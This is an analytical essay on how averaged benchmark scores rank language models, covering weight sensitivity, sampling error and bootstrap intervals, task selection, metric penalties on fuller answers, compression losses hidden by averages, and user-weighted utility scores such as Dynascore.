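| Lead | Task whose weight changes | Weight now | Weight at which the order reverses |
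|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaT5 over XLM-ProphetNet | Dialogue | 16.7% | 6.07 / 7.07 = 86% |
| mT5 over mBART-50 | Question answering | 16.7% | 0.90 / 6.90 = 13% |

BanglaT5's lead is robust because dialogue would need 86% of the weight to overturn it, and anyone who cares about dialogue that much has little use for a six-task average. mT5's lead over mBART-50 is more fragile. Adding two tasks to the benchmark would reduce the weight of question answering to 12.5%, and if the results on those tasks were like the average of the other five, mBART-50 would move ahead.

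A harsher test lets weight move between any tasks and finds the smallest shift that reverses the order of two models. For mT5 and mBART-50, moving 2.8 percentage points from question answering to cross-lingual summarisation is enough. For BanglaT5 and XLM-ProphetNet, it takes a shift of 49 points, which leaves dialogue with about two-thirds of the total weight.

These figures still depend on the units. After min-max scaling, dialogue would need 82% of the weight to put XLM-ProphetNet ahead of BanglaT5, almost the same as before, while mBART-50 is already ahead of mT5.

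### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A lead can also be an accident of which items are in the test. The standard error of a score is roughly how much it would vary if researchers drew new test items of the same kind. If the errors on T equally weighted tasks are independent, the standard error of the overall score is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_T²) / T

When two models answer the same items, the right measure of uncertainty in their comparison is the standard error of their item-by-item differences. Suppose one model answers 620 of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 600. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the 2-point lead has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it could easily be chance. But if the models' scores differed on only 100 questions, the item-by-item standard error is 1.0 point, because the other 900 add no noise to the comparison. The lead is then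 about twice its standard error.

*Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared significance tests on 73,471 pairs of systems for translation, summarisation, dialogue and image captioning. The paired t-test, which uses item-by-item differences, gave a significant result for 41% of system pairs. Mood's test, which ignores the pairing by item, gave one for only 21%, but it also compares medians instead of means, so pairing may not explain the whole gap. The sign test, which is paired and looks at the median difference, gave one for 35%.

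Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the differences on individual BanglaNLG tasks for significance, but the average gain in their text has no error attached. Estimating the error in mT5's lead over mBART-50 requires some assumptions, because the results table doesn't include item scores. Suppose that one model is right and the other wrong on a quarter of the questions, and that on every other task the item-by-item differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. (This treats BLEU as an average of item scores, which it isn't.)

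| Task | Test items | Standard error of the lead | Share of the overall variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1,012 | 0.31 | 5% |
| Summaries | 1,012 | 0.31 | 5% |
| Question answering | 2,504 | 0.99 | 51% |
| Dialogue | 6,640 | 0.12 | 1% |
| Headlines | 1,012 | 0.31 | 5% |
| Cross-lingual summaries | 155 | 0.80 | 33% |

The overall lead then has a standard error of 0.23 points. mT5's lead of 0.25 points is barely larger, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. BanglaT5's lead of 3.8 points over mT5 would be about 16 times the standard error. The table also shows that adding cross-lingual summaries would reduce this error, because the current 155 produce a third of the variance. Doubling the dialogue set would hardly reduce it.

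### Intervals for the overall score

The bootstrap avoids most of these assumptions when item-level outputs are available. A computer draws a new test set of the original size for each task by picking items at random, with repeats allowed, and then recalculates the overall score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form a 95% confidence interval. The method also works for BLEU, since the computer can pool the n-gram counts again for each draw. To compare two models, the computer scores both on the same draw and records the difference each time.

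Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the bootstrap to a benchmark of 19 image-classification tasks. The top two models averaged 68.0 and 67.6 in accuracy. The interval for the difference ran from −0.1 to 0.8, so the test didn't establish which was better. Both were clearly ahead of the third model, at 66.4. The leaderboard didn't include the models' individual answers, so the researchers simulated answers that matched the published accuracies. Real models often fail on the same items, so intervals from real answers might be narrower.

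They also tried a Bayesian model, which combines the results with prior expectations. In a made-up example, model B is better than model A on one task with 200 questions, and the two models are equal on two tasks with 10,000 and 20,000 questions. The bootstrap interval for the overall difference included zero, while the Bayesian interval correctly favoured B. But it did so only because the priors already assumed an accuracy of 52.5% for B and 50% for A. With the same prior for both models, the Bayesian interval would include zero too.

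Their plots of task weights are more useful because they combine sampling error with the reversal test. Each point in a triangle represents one way of dividing the weight among three kinds of image. The colour shows which model is best with those weights, and grey means the top two are too close to tell apart. Rotation, the sixth-best model by plain average, was best when most of the weight went to structured tasks, such as judging an object's distance. A text-generation benchmark could use the same kind of plot for translation, summarisation and dialogue.

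None of these intervals covers the choice of tasks, a biased metric, or the luck of a particular training run.

### Sorting models into rough tiers

An overall score can often distinguish strong models from weak ones, even when neighbouring models are too close to separate. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) tested models on eight Danish tasks, including summarising news and answering questions people posted on Twitter. They averaged the min-max scaled scores into an index from 0 to 100, then used 10,000 bootstrap samples to check which differences were significant.

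The GPT-4 models all scored about the same, and clearly higher than the GPT-3 models. Mixtral 8x7B (54) and Qwen1.5 7B Chat (50) were too close to separate, as were Llama 3 8B (23) and Llama 2 7B (20). That precision is reasonable for test sets of 33 to 605 items.

The tiers overlap because there may be no significant difference between models A and B, or between B and C, even though A is significantly better than C. Any sharp line between tiers will therefore separate some models that aren't significantly different, so a shortlist should include the models just below the line.

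Holm and colleagues also asked Danish speakers to compare 18 of the models by using them. The index correlated at about 0.8 with the resulting ranking (interval 0.6 to 0.9). The order near the top differed, and Claude models did better against GPT-4 than they had on the index. The index was a good guide to which models were broadly better, but it was less reliable for picking the best one.

### Do scores follow one common factor?

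An average is easier to justify if models that are good at one task tend to be good at the others. Each task then measures partly the same thing, and averaging cancels out much of what is specific to each one. Researchers check this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations between scores.

On current benchmarks, a single variable explains most of the variation in models' scores. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the 96 model configurations on the July 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard that had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance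 for 156 models on ten benchmarks from the same source.

The average correlation r gives an idea of how much the choice of tasks matters. An average over T tasks should have a correlation of about

T × r / (1 + (T − 1) × r)

with an average over T other tasks of the same kind. For Zhu's twelve benchmarks this is 0.98, so a different dozen would rank the models almost identically. In BanglaNLG, the average rank correlation between tasks is only 0.42, which gives 0.81 for six tasks. Dialogue fits worst, with correlations of 0.09 with translation and −0.26 with question answering. Six models are too few for precise figures, but the contrast is large.

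Part of the common factor is progress over time. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, and adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. A leaderboard with both old and new models will therefore look more one-dimensional than a shortlist of current rivals, so an average is probably better for ranking a wide range of models than for choosing among the best ones. Zhu also found that several factors predicted a model's score on a left-out benchmark slightly better than one did, but one factor did better with prediction methods based on decision trees.

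Zhu's benchmarks include knowledge, coding and office work but no standard translation, summarisation or dialogue tasks, and the evidence for those tasks is mixed. Holm and colleagues found one dominant factor in their Danish tasks, but multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense contributed most to it. A small Danish model (1.1 billion parameters) wrote well but failed on knowledge and understanding, which a single factor can't explain. When Holm and colleagues ran the same analysis on HELM Lite, which includes translation, they needed two factors.

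Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, 19 of which were generation tasks, more than in the other studies. They settled on eight factors. News summarisation shared a factor with answering questions about documents, while DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, was grouped with tasks such as recognising paraphrases and sentiment. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, had also found that summarisation and reading comprehension shared a factor, separate from reasoning, but they used only 29 models, all now old.

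The eight-factor and one-factor results contradict each other less than they seem to. Maimon and colleagues assumed that their factors were uncorrelated, which tends to split a general ability into several factors, and the number of factors also depends on the rule for when to stop adding them. The safest reading is that summarisation and document-based question answering can reasonably share an average, while dialogue may need a separate score. There is too little evidence on translation to say whether it belongs in the average.

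### Tracking one model and catching regressions

An average score works well for comparing versions of one model, because most of the metrics' biases affect every version in much the same way and cancel out. The comparison requires the same tasks, prompts, metrics and scaling constants for every version, and the biases may not cancel if training changes the model's style.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, studied which ways of calculating an overall score give a reliable signal during training. They saved 11 versions, or checkpoints, of each of 26 small models and scored them in many ways. A good method should show steady improvement as training continues, put the best model far above a random one relative to the noise, and keep the ranking of models stable from one checkpoint to the next.

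These three tests mostly favoured the same choices for multiple-choice tasks, but they disagreed on four choices out of five for 18 Norwegian generation tasks. The table shows the option that won most often on each test, with its share of the comparisons.

| Choice | Steady improvement | Distance from random | Stable order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Five (100%) | None (67%) | Five (86%) |
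| Prompts per task | Best of several (52%) | Mean of several (67%) | One (62%) |
| Rescaling | None (80%) | z-score (81%) | None (61%) |
| Average over | Tasks (71%) | Categories of task (98%) | Tasks (59%) |
| Choosing each word | At random, by probability (67%) | At random, by probability (56%) | At random, by probability (68%) |

For following one model's progress, the most relevant test is whether the score improves steadily, and five solved examples with a plain mean of unscaled task scores do best on it. For choosing between sets of training data, a stable ranking matters more. The results for generation come from only six models, and Qian and colleagues warn that a method can pass all three tests while measuring something narrow. The choice of method can matter a great deal even for multiple-choice tasks, where two plausible methods rank the six Norwegian models in largely opposite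 orders (Kendall's τ of −0.6).

A single dip between checkpoints is weak evidence of a regression. Hofmann and colleagues added up all the rises and falls in a model's benchmark score during training and divided the total by the net change. With six existing ways of selecting test items, this ratio averaged between 10 and 31, so most of the movement was back and forth, although the ratio is also high when a model barely improves. Choosing items to suit the model's current ability lowered the average to between 3 and 11.

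An overall score is most useful for detecting a small decline across many tasks. With the standard errors estimated for BanglaNLG, a drop of half a point on every task would lower the overall score by about twice its standard error. Of the individual task scores, only the dialogue score would fall that far relative to its own error. But a model could lose up to 2.8 points on summarization alone before the overall score fell by twice its error, whereas a loss of 0.6 would be detectable in the summarization score. Developers should therefore set alerts for each task score as well as for the average.

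### Summarising a table too large to read

Maimon and colleagues studied 60 models and 44 tasks, which produce 2,640 scores. That is too many for readers to compare the models score by score, so an average for each model gives them a place to start. The plain average of the task scores summarized the models fairly well. For 13 models that people had also rated on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, it had a correlation of about 0.86 with the ratings. The correlation was only 0.73 for the average of the eight factor scores.

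One question-answering task did better than either, at 0.97, though with only 13 models, the best of 44 tasks will score high partly by luck. Maimon and colleagues take this as a sign that Arena voters reward a narrow range of abilities. They also found two models with very different strengths but nearly equal Arena ratings (1322 and 1316), so the averages are most useful when the task scores are printed beside them.

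## When does the overall score point to the wrong model?

People often need a model for one main job, such as translating customers' messages or answering questions about documents. The model with the highest overall score may be wrong for that job, even if cost and speed don't matter. This can happen for several reasons, most of which leave signs in the table of task scores.

### Different strengths behind similar totals

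Nagoudi and colleagues found that AraT5v2, a model built for Arabic, had the best Dolphin-H score and came first on 30 of Dolphin's 50 test sets. But someone translating social media posts that mix Egyptian Arabic with English would do better with mT0, a multilingual model.

| | Metric | AraT5v2 | AraBART | mT0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin-H | Average | 27.8 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| Egyptian Arabic mixed with English, into English | BLEU | 3.2 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
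| Algerian Arabic mixed with French, into French | BLEU | 16.2 | 18.7 | 10.9 |
| Question answering (LAReQA) | F1 | 29.9 | 45.0 | 63.6 |
| Correcting grammar (ZAEBUC) | F0.5 | 84.9 | 82.1 | 47.3 |
| English into standard Arabic | BLEU | 28.1 | 24.1 | 23.8 |

(F0.5 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision.)

AraBART and mT0 are only 0.12 points apart overall, but mT0 scores 19 points higher on LAReQA and AraBART scores 35 points higher on grammar correction. The overall score therefore doesn't help a user choose between them for either task.

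The Egyptian result needs some caution because the test set is small and a BLEU of 7 is still very poor. The gap is much larger than the variation between training runs, but every run used the same 250 test sentences. mT0 also leads on two other test sets that mix Arabic with English, by 11.4 to 6.3 and 8.6 to 5.9, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. AraT5v2 leads on the two sets that mix Arabic with French. Across all five sets, mT0 averages 10.0 and AraT5v2 averages 9.2, so even a separate score for mixed-language translation would hide most of the difference.

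Nagoudi and colleagues also compared AraT5v2 with two general models, BLOOMZ and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, on samples of 200 examples from 16 test sets. AraT5v2 beat both on all but two sets, which were mixed-language. On Jordanian Arabic mixed with English, ChatGPT scored 40.9 when the prompt included ten solved examples, while AraT5v2 scored 5.6.

The overall winner often loses a task by very little. AraT5v2 scores 22.3 on one set of news titles, second to AraBART's 22.8, and choosing it for that task would do no real harm. But on LAReQA it trails mT0 by 34 points. A user therefore needs to know how far the winner trails on the relevant task.

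Averaging ranks instead of scores doesn't remove the problem. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of giving a language model access to past information. DCI-Lite, which lets the model search the raw text, had the best average rank over nine benchmarks but the lowest score on questions about a personal chat history, 45.0. The best method on those questions scored 66.5 and ranked sixth overall.

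*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measures how common such differences are. It introduces BenchHub, which sorts the questions from 54 existing benchmarks by subject, skill and cultural focus. If d(k) is one model's lead over another in category k, the "profile gap" between them over K categories is

[|d(1)| + |d(2)| + … + |d(K)|] / K

The profile gap ignores the sign of each difference between two models, so leads and deficits can't cancel. Among 15 open-weight models, the pairs within five points of each other overall had a median overall gap of 1.24 points on the English questions, but a median profile gap of 4.7 points by subject and 5.0 by skill. In 29.5% of all pairs, the model that did better on science questions did worse on questions about art and sports.

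Anyone with a table of task scores can do the same calculation. In BanglaNLG, mT5 and mBART-50 are 0.25 points apart overall, but their profile gap is 2.1 points. When the profile gap is several times the overall gap, the models may have different strengths that cancel out in the average. Noise also raises the profile gap, so a large one is a reason to read the task scores closely, not proof of a real difference.

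### The choice of tasks

A model can also come first because of which tasks the designers happened to include. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) averaged the scores of about 55 models over every possible set of four of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different rankings of the top three.

They did the same for Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs efficiently. Leaving out either the nested-list task or the path-finding task changed the winner. The model with the best overall score was a reasonable all-round choice, but it didn't come first on any of the five tasks they list, so someone who needed only one of them could have found a better model.

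BanglaT5 has the highest mean in all 20 possible sets of three tasks from BanglaNLG's six. mBART-50 comes second in nine of these sets, mT5 in six, IndicBART (unified) in four and XLM-ProphetNet in one. mT5's second place on the full benchmark therefore depends heavily on which tasks are included.

Splitting tasks can have the same effect as adding them. If BanglaNLG counted each direction of translation and cross-lingual summarisation as a separate task, for a total of eight, mBART-50 would overtake mT5 by 0.04 points on the same outputs. Dehghani and colleagues describe a similar case in an image benchmark, where two tasks use the same pictures, which gives that kind of picture extra weight.

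More recent benchmarks are also sensitive to which tasks are chosen. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), which tests ten models on classifying brain signals, compared rankings on random sets of five tasks with the ranking on all 22. The correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, with a median of 0.92. With five tasks, typically only two of the 45 pairs of models differed significantly, compared with 15 with all the tasks.

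Adding test items won't necessarily make the ranking more reliable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that a benchmark with many observations can still rank models poorly if its results vary much more with the tasks and the software around the models than with the models themselves.

A model's score also depends on the mix of questions within a task. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* finds that humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the questions on Chatbot Arena but more than half of MMLU, although people use both to judge general ability. The researchers drew test sets of 1,000 English questions in four ways, two of which copied the subject mix of an existing benchmark. On average, a model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points between the four.

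To check a ranking for this problem, readers can recalculate it on different subsets of the tasks and look for tasks that are near-copies of each other. They can also check that at least one task resembles the job the model will do. A task's name may not be enough to judge this by, because BenchHub's classifier placed 65.1% of the English questions outside their benchmark's advertised subjects. ToolBench, which tests the use of software tools, includes questions that require knowledge of old basketball teams.

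### Penalties for a fuller answer

The overall score can also point to the wrong model because a task score is itself misleading. People preferred GPT-3's summaries even though they ranked lower on ROUGE, and question-answering scores can penalise a model's style even more heavily.

Suppose a reference answer has r words, and a model gives all of them plus e extra words. Recall is 1 and precision is r / (r + e), so

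F1 = 2r / (2r + e)

Chen and colleagues give the example of a question whose reference answer is "Sweden". Answering "Sweden" gets an F1 of 1.00, while "The country is Sweden" gets 0.40 (their version counts "the" as a word). With a reference of 20 words, three extra words would lower F1 only to 0.93. The penalty for extra words is therefore largest on tasks with short reference answers.

Chen and colleagues also show that changing only the prompt that asked for the answer raised the same model's token F1 from 18.7 to 52.9. In a six-task average, that would add 5.7 points to the overall score, more than BanglaT5's lead over the second-best model in BanglaNLG. Chen and colleagues used a language model as judge, instead of token F1, for their main question-answering results.

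Tests with long documents have the same problem. *HELMET* (2024) found that models often answered questions about stories correctly but with little of the reference's wording. *L-Eval* (2023) found that very long answers made scoring against references unreliable. When it added the desired length to each instruction, Kendall's τ between the ROUGE-L and human rankings of models rose from 0.5 to 0.8.

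Longer answers sometimes score higher than shorter ones. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) studied questions that need a paragraph or more, and found that cutting its model's answers short lowered their ROUGE-L scores. *HELMET* found that some repetitive summaries from a Mistral model got high ROUGE-L scores. Overlap metrics give higher scores to answers of about the same length as the reference, so whether longer or shorter answers benefit depends on the dataset.

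A model has probably lost points for the style of its answers if it does well on multiple-choice questions or with a judge but badly on exact match and token F1. A large gap between its exact match and token F1 scores also suggests this. The user can then rerun a sample with the desired length and format in the prompt. If the score rises sharply, as it did for Chen and colleagues, the original ranking partly reflected answer style.

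### Losses that a stable average hides

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. They may remove some of its weights or layers (pruning) or store the weights with fewer bits (quantization). Even if the average score barely changes, the compressed model may not be a good replacement for the original.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested Qwen3-8B before and after the pruning method WANDA removed half of its weights. They asked the same questions in an open format and as multiple choice. Averaged over nine languages, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8% on multiple choice and from 46.9% to 37.8% on open answers. The open-answer average hides an even larger difference between languages, with a drop of 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

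The pruned model often still had the right answer among its most likely outputs. For 39% of the Swahili questions that the original model got right in both formats, the pruned model could pick the answer from a list but not produce it. Adding one solved example to the prompt shrank the Swahili gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5.

Some of the loss may come from a change in answer style. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the second answer as wrong, but it is vague rather than false.

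Further training may restore some of a pruned model's abilities more than others. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and then trained them on answers from the originals. A Llama model kept nearly 90% of its original performance on classification tasks but only 63.4% on tasks that required writing out an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Training specifically on such problems raised it only to 51.5%.

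In a benchmark with ten tasks, that remaining loss of 27.8 points would lower the average by 2.8 points. Gains of about three points on each of the other nine tasks would cancel it out in the average. Summarisation scores might not reveal the damage either. When Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time, scores on XSum stayed mostly stable while scores on mathematics and programming sometimes collapsed.

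Quantization can have similar but often smaller effects. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) reduced a model that handles images and text from 16 bits per weight to four. The average over its text tasks changed by less than a point, but the score on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, fell by 3.2 points. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which four-bit quantization reduced performance by 1% to 3% on workflow planning and tool use, but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications.

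Two tests of the same skill can also give different results. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) measured coverage, the share of problems a model can solve in several attempts. After 30% pruning, GLM-4.7-Flash kept 94.4% of its coverage on the programming test HumanEval+ but only 59.2% on the more demanding LiveCodeBench-v6. A user who saw only the HumanEval+ result would have little reason to expect trouble with harder code.

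The relevant table here compares the same model's task scores before and after the change. Dividing each new score by the old one gives the share that the model kept, and the lowest share matters more than the mean. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) found large differences between types of task and also advises against judging compression by average performance alone. For multiple-choice tasks, it helps to subtract the score for random guessing first, as that paper does.

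### Optimising for the average

A high overall score can also result from developers working on whichever tasks have scores that are easiest to raise. To get the highest macro-average from a fixed number of hours, a developer should always spend the next hour on the task where it will add the most points, regardless of how much those points matter to users.

Suppose raising a score by one point takes one day of work on question answering and four days on summarisation. Twenty days would then add 20 points to question answering or five to summarisation. The first choice would raise a six-task average by 3.3 points and the second by 0.8. A developer who wants to top the leaderboard would work only on question answering, even if most users needed better summaries. In practice, gains usually become harder as a score rises, so at some point switching tasks would raise the average faster.

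Zhang and Hardt raised this concern about benchmarks whose tasks differ in difficulty. Dehghani and colleagues add that because scores are capped, models can raise their average more on tasks where they are far below the maximum. In an extreme case they describe, agents outscored people by so much on a few Atari games, such as Atlantis, that those games dominated the mean across all games. Researchers increasingly reported the median instead, which a huge score on one game can't inflate.

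The choice of tasks can also favour one type of model. By Dehghani and colleagues' count, seven of the eight GLUE tasks involve comparing two or more pieces of text. This helps models that process the texts together, although doing so often takes too much computation for large applications. Researchers needed good GLUE results to get their papers accepted, so they had a reason to keep improving this type of model.

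Most of this evidence is indirect, because developers rarely publish how they divided their effort. The prompt example does show that some points take little effort to gain, since Chen and colleagues raised token F1 by 34 points without making the model any more capable. WMT's organisers also suspected some teams of training translation systems on the metric that would score them, which can raise scores without users noticing any improvement.

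If one or two tasks supply nearly all of a new model's gain in overall score over the developer's previous model, the new model may be no better for other jobs. Each task's share of the improvement is its gain divided by the sum of all the gains. It also helps to check whether scores have risen on a different test of the same skill, preferably one that the developer didn't report. A real improvement in question answering should carry over to new questions and a different metric, while an improvement in matching one dataset's format probably won't.

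### Can any summary serve every purpose?

Defenders of overall scores can reply that no single number could identify the best model for every job, so it's unfair to criticize the average for not doing so. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* partly agrees, calling aggregate scores "vital for high-level progress tracking".

Its own examples also suggest that the harm from using a general ranking can be small. For a legal chatbot, a general set of questions put Qwen3-Next-80B first and Qwen3-30B second, while a set chosen for the job reversed them. For a guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two models were the same on both sets, although the places below them changed. In both cases, testing the top five models from the general ranking would have found the best one for the job.

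The reply is strongest when the task scores are accurate and one user needs something unusual. It is a weaker defence of the choice of tasks, because although designers have to choose some set, they can publish how the ranking changes with other reasonable sets. Dehghani and colleagues also object that averaging favours well-rounded models over specialists, which may not match what practitioners want.

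If token F1 marks down a correct answer for being a full sentence, the score is misleading even for someone who only cares about question answering. Readers also need the task scores behind an average. No average could have suited both the English and the Swahili users of Wen and colleagues' pruned model, but separate scores for the two languages would have warned the Swahili users.

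## How would a user's own needs change the score?

Separate task scores can show a user that a model is weak in a particular language or skill, but they leave out price, speed and everything else the benchmark doesn't test. Each user could instead decide which properties go into the score and how much each one counts. Economists would call the result a utility function, which measures how much a particular person values an option, given all its relevant properties.

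### The case against one ranking for everyone

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) argues for this approach. It compares what practitioners gain from using a model with what a leaderboard rewards.

1. A leaderboard rewards rank. A more accurate model gains nothing unless it overtakes another one.
2. Practitioners benefit from accuracy itself, so even a small improvement can be worth something to them.
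3. Practitioners also care about size, energy use, speed, fairness and robustness to unusual inputs, none of which affects a model's rank on a typical leaderboard.
4. They weigh these properties differently. One may prefer a large model with 95% accuracy, and another a smaller model with 90%.
5. No single ranking can therefore match everyone's preferences.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a task on which a simple word-sequence model scores 78%, an older neural network 81% and the best model, based on BERT, 92%. A compact model that scored about 85% would suit someone with limited hardware. But the leaderboard gives researchers little reason to build one, so few will exist.

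The first premise is a simplification, because most leaderboards show scores next to the ranks. Researchers also build efficient models without this reward. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its language understanding. But the conclusion needs only the third and fourth premises, as long as users differ enough to make different choices. If one model were better, cheaper and faster than all the others, a single ranking would be enough to find it.

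They propose that leaderboards require developers to report model size, energy efficiency and speed. They also suggest reporting how well a model performs for the group of people it serves worst. Users could then set their own weights and filter out models that are too large. A leaderboard could also serve one type of user, such as game programmers who need fast responses.

Leaderboards have since adopted parts of this. Artificial Analysis publishes cost figures and professional indexes, although its main index still excludes cost. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a 2025 method, goes further and produces a different ranking for each prompt.

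### When can a weighted sum represent what someone wants?

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Their theory of multi-attribute utility covers choices between options with several properties. The simplest utility function is additive:

U(m) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are model m's properties, such as its task scores and price. Each function v converts a property into a value from 0 (the worst model under consideration) to 1 (the best). The weights w add up to 1.

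The main condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that the trade-offs a person would accept among any group of properties don't depend on the levels of the others (*Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence*, 2015). If this is true of three or more properties and some mild technical conditions hold, some additive function will rank the options as the person would.

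*Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, uses a restaurant meal to show how one preference can depend on another. Most people choose a main dish without looking at the wine list, but their choice of wine depends on the dish. A newsroom that translates foreign articles and then summarises the translations would have a similar problem. Better summarisation helps little if the translations are garbled, so the value of a point of summarisation depends on the translation score, which no fixed set of weights can express. Correlated scores aren't a problem in themselves, since a buyer can want both a nicer car and a lower price even though nicer cars cost more.

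A weighted sum of raw scores also assumes that each v is a straight line, so a point is worth the same at every level. In the manual's counterexample, extra office space matters a lot at first but much less beyond about 250 square metres. Gains in a translation score might likewise matter a lot until readers can follow the text, and less after that.

A function that ranks options correctly may not show how much better one is than another. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that some papers justify an additive function by preferential independence without mentioning the further assumptions about strength of preference. A user's weighted score could put three models in the right order, yet a ten-point lead might not be worth twice as much as a five-point one.

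### Why weights aren't importance ratings

In the formula above, a property's weight measures how much the user values moving from the worst model to the best on that property, relative to the same move on the others. It depends on how far apart the models are as well as on how much the user cares about the property. A car buyer may consider price very important, but if the cars on the shortlist differ by only £200, price should get a low weight.

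The manual recommends swing weighting, in which people compare these moves directly. In its example, a family is choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but every toaster on the shortlist toasts fairly evenly. The family therefore gives 15 of the 100 points to evenness and 30 points to a £12 difference in price.

Suppose a BanglaNLG user cares only about translation and question answering. The models' scores range over 2.9 points on translation and 16.5 on question answering, and the user considers these two differences equally valuable, so each task gets a weight of 50%. Adding a seventh model with a translation score of 15.65 would triple the translation range. The translation weight would then have to rise to 75% to keep the same trade-off between points, even though the user's needs hadn't changed.

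People rarely make this adjustment unaided. In two experiments, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) found that weights based on direct ratings of importance didn't change with the range at all. Swing weights did change, but less than the theory requires. Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts also set weights by importance alone. Users of a leaderboard with sliders labelled "importance" would probably make the same mistake.

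### Compensation and its alternatives

Every additive score allows compensation, meaning that a good result on one property can offset a bad result on another. The winning toaster had the worst rating of the seven for drawbacks, but it was cheap and took thick bread. This is fine if the family can live with the drawbacks. A hospital may not want a model that translates dosage instructions badly, even if it writes excellent summaries.

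The simplest alternative is a minimum threshold. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) suggests eliminating options below an absolute minimum before calculating any weighted score. For search systems, *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) describes how a leaderboard can either set a maximum cost and rank the remaining systems by accuracy, or set a minimum accuracy and rank them by cost.

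A threshold can also restore preferential independence. If the newsroom first rejects every model whose translations are unreadable, it may be able to value summarisation in the remaining models regardless of how well they translate. But it would also reject a model that falls just below the threshold, even when the shortfall is smaller than the sampling error.

Ranking models by their worst task score is stricter, because high scores on other tasks can't make up for a low one. This works for accuracy in several languages, where it would have shown the pruned model's losses in Swahili. When tasks use different metrics, the scores need a common scale before the worst one can be identified. Every BanglaNLG model has its lowest raw score in cross-lingual summarisation, so the ranking would depend on that task alone and leave out the other five. After min-max scaling, four of the six models would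 tie at zero because each scores lowest on at least one task.

A third option is to list every model that no other model dominates. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on everything and better on something. This method needs no weights or common scale. In BanglaNLG, the list contains only BanglaT5 and XLM-ProphetNet. Without BanglaT5, it would contain all five other models. Adding price to the comparison can lengthen the list but can't shorten it, unless two models are tied on everything else. The method is good for discarding clearly inferior models but often leaves too many to choose from.

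### Dynascore and its exchange rates

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) applied the utility argument to a working leaderboard. The platform ran submitted models itself and measured their performance, throughput (examples processed per second), memory use, fairness and robustness. It combined these measurements into a Dynascore, whose weights users could change.

The method borrows the marginal rate of substitution from economics, which is how much of one good a person would give up for a little more of another while staying equally satisfied. Ma and colleagues had no data on users' preferences, so they estimated the rate from the models. They put the models in order of performance and compared neighbours x(i) and x(i+1). For a property M, the average rate over n models is

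AMRS(M) = mean of |M(x(i)) − M(x(i+1))| / |perf(x(i)) − perf(x(i+1))|, for i = 1 to n − 1

Dividing a property by its rate converts it into points of performance. The final score is a weighted sum:

Dynascore(x) = sum over all properties of w(M) × M(x) / AMRS(M)

Performance has a rate of 1 and a default weight of 50%, and the other properties share the remaining 50% equally. Memory use counts as memory saved out of 16 GB, so that higher values are better.

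Ma and colleagues chose this method partly because averaging z-scores gave odd results. On a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the average z-score ranked T5, a capable model that uses a lot of memory, below a baseline that always gives the same answer. Dynascore puts T5 ahead, 37.5 to 22.8.

However, the exchange rates are hard to defend. The published results for sentiment analysis give these figures for memory:

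| Neighbouring models | Gap in performance, points | Gap in memory, GB | GB per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa and RoBERTa | 2.33 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| RoBERTa and T5 | 0.54 | 4.92 | 9.11 |
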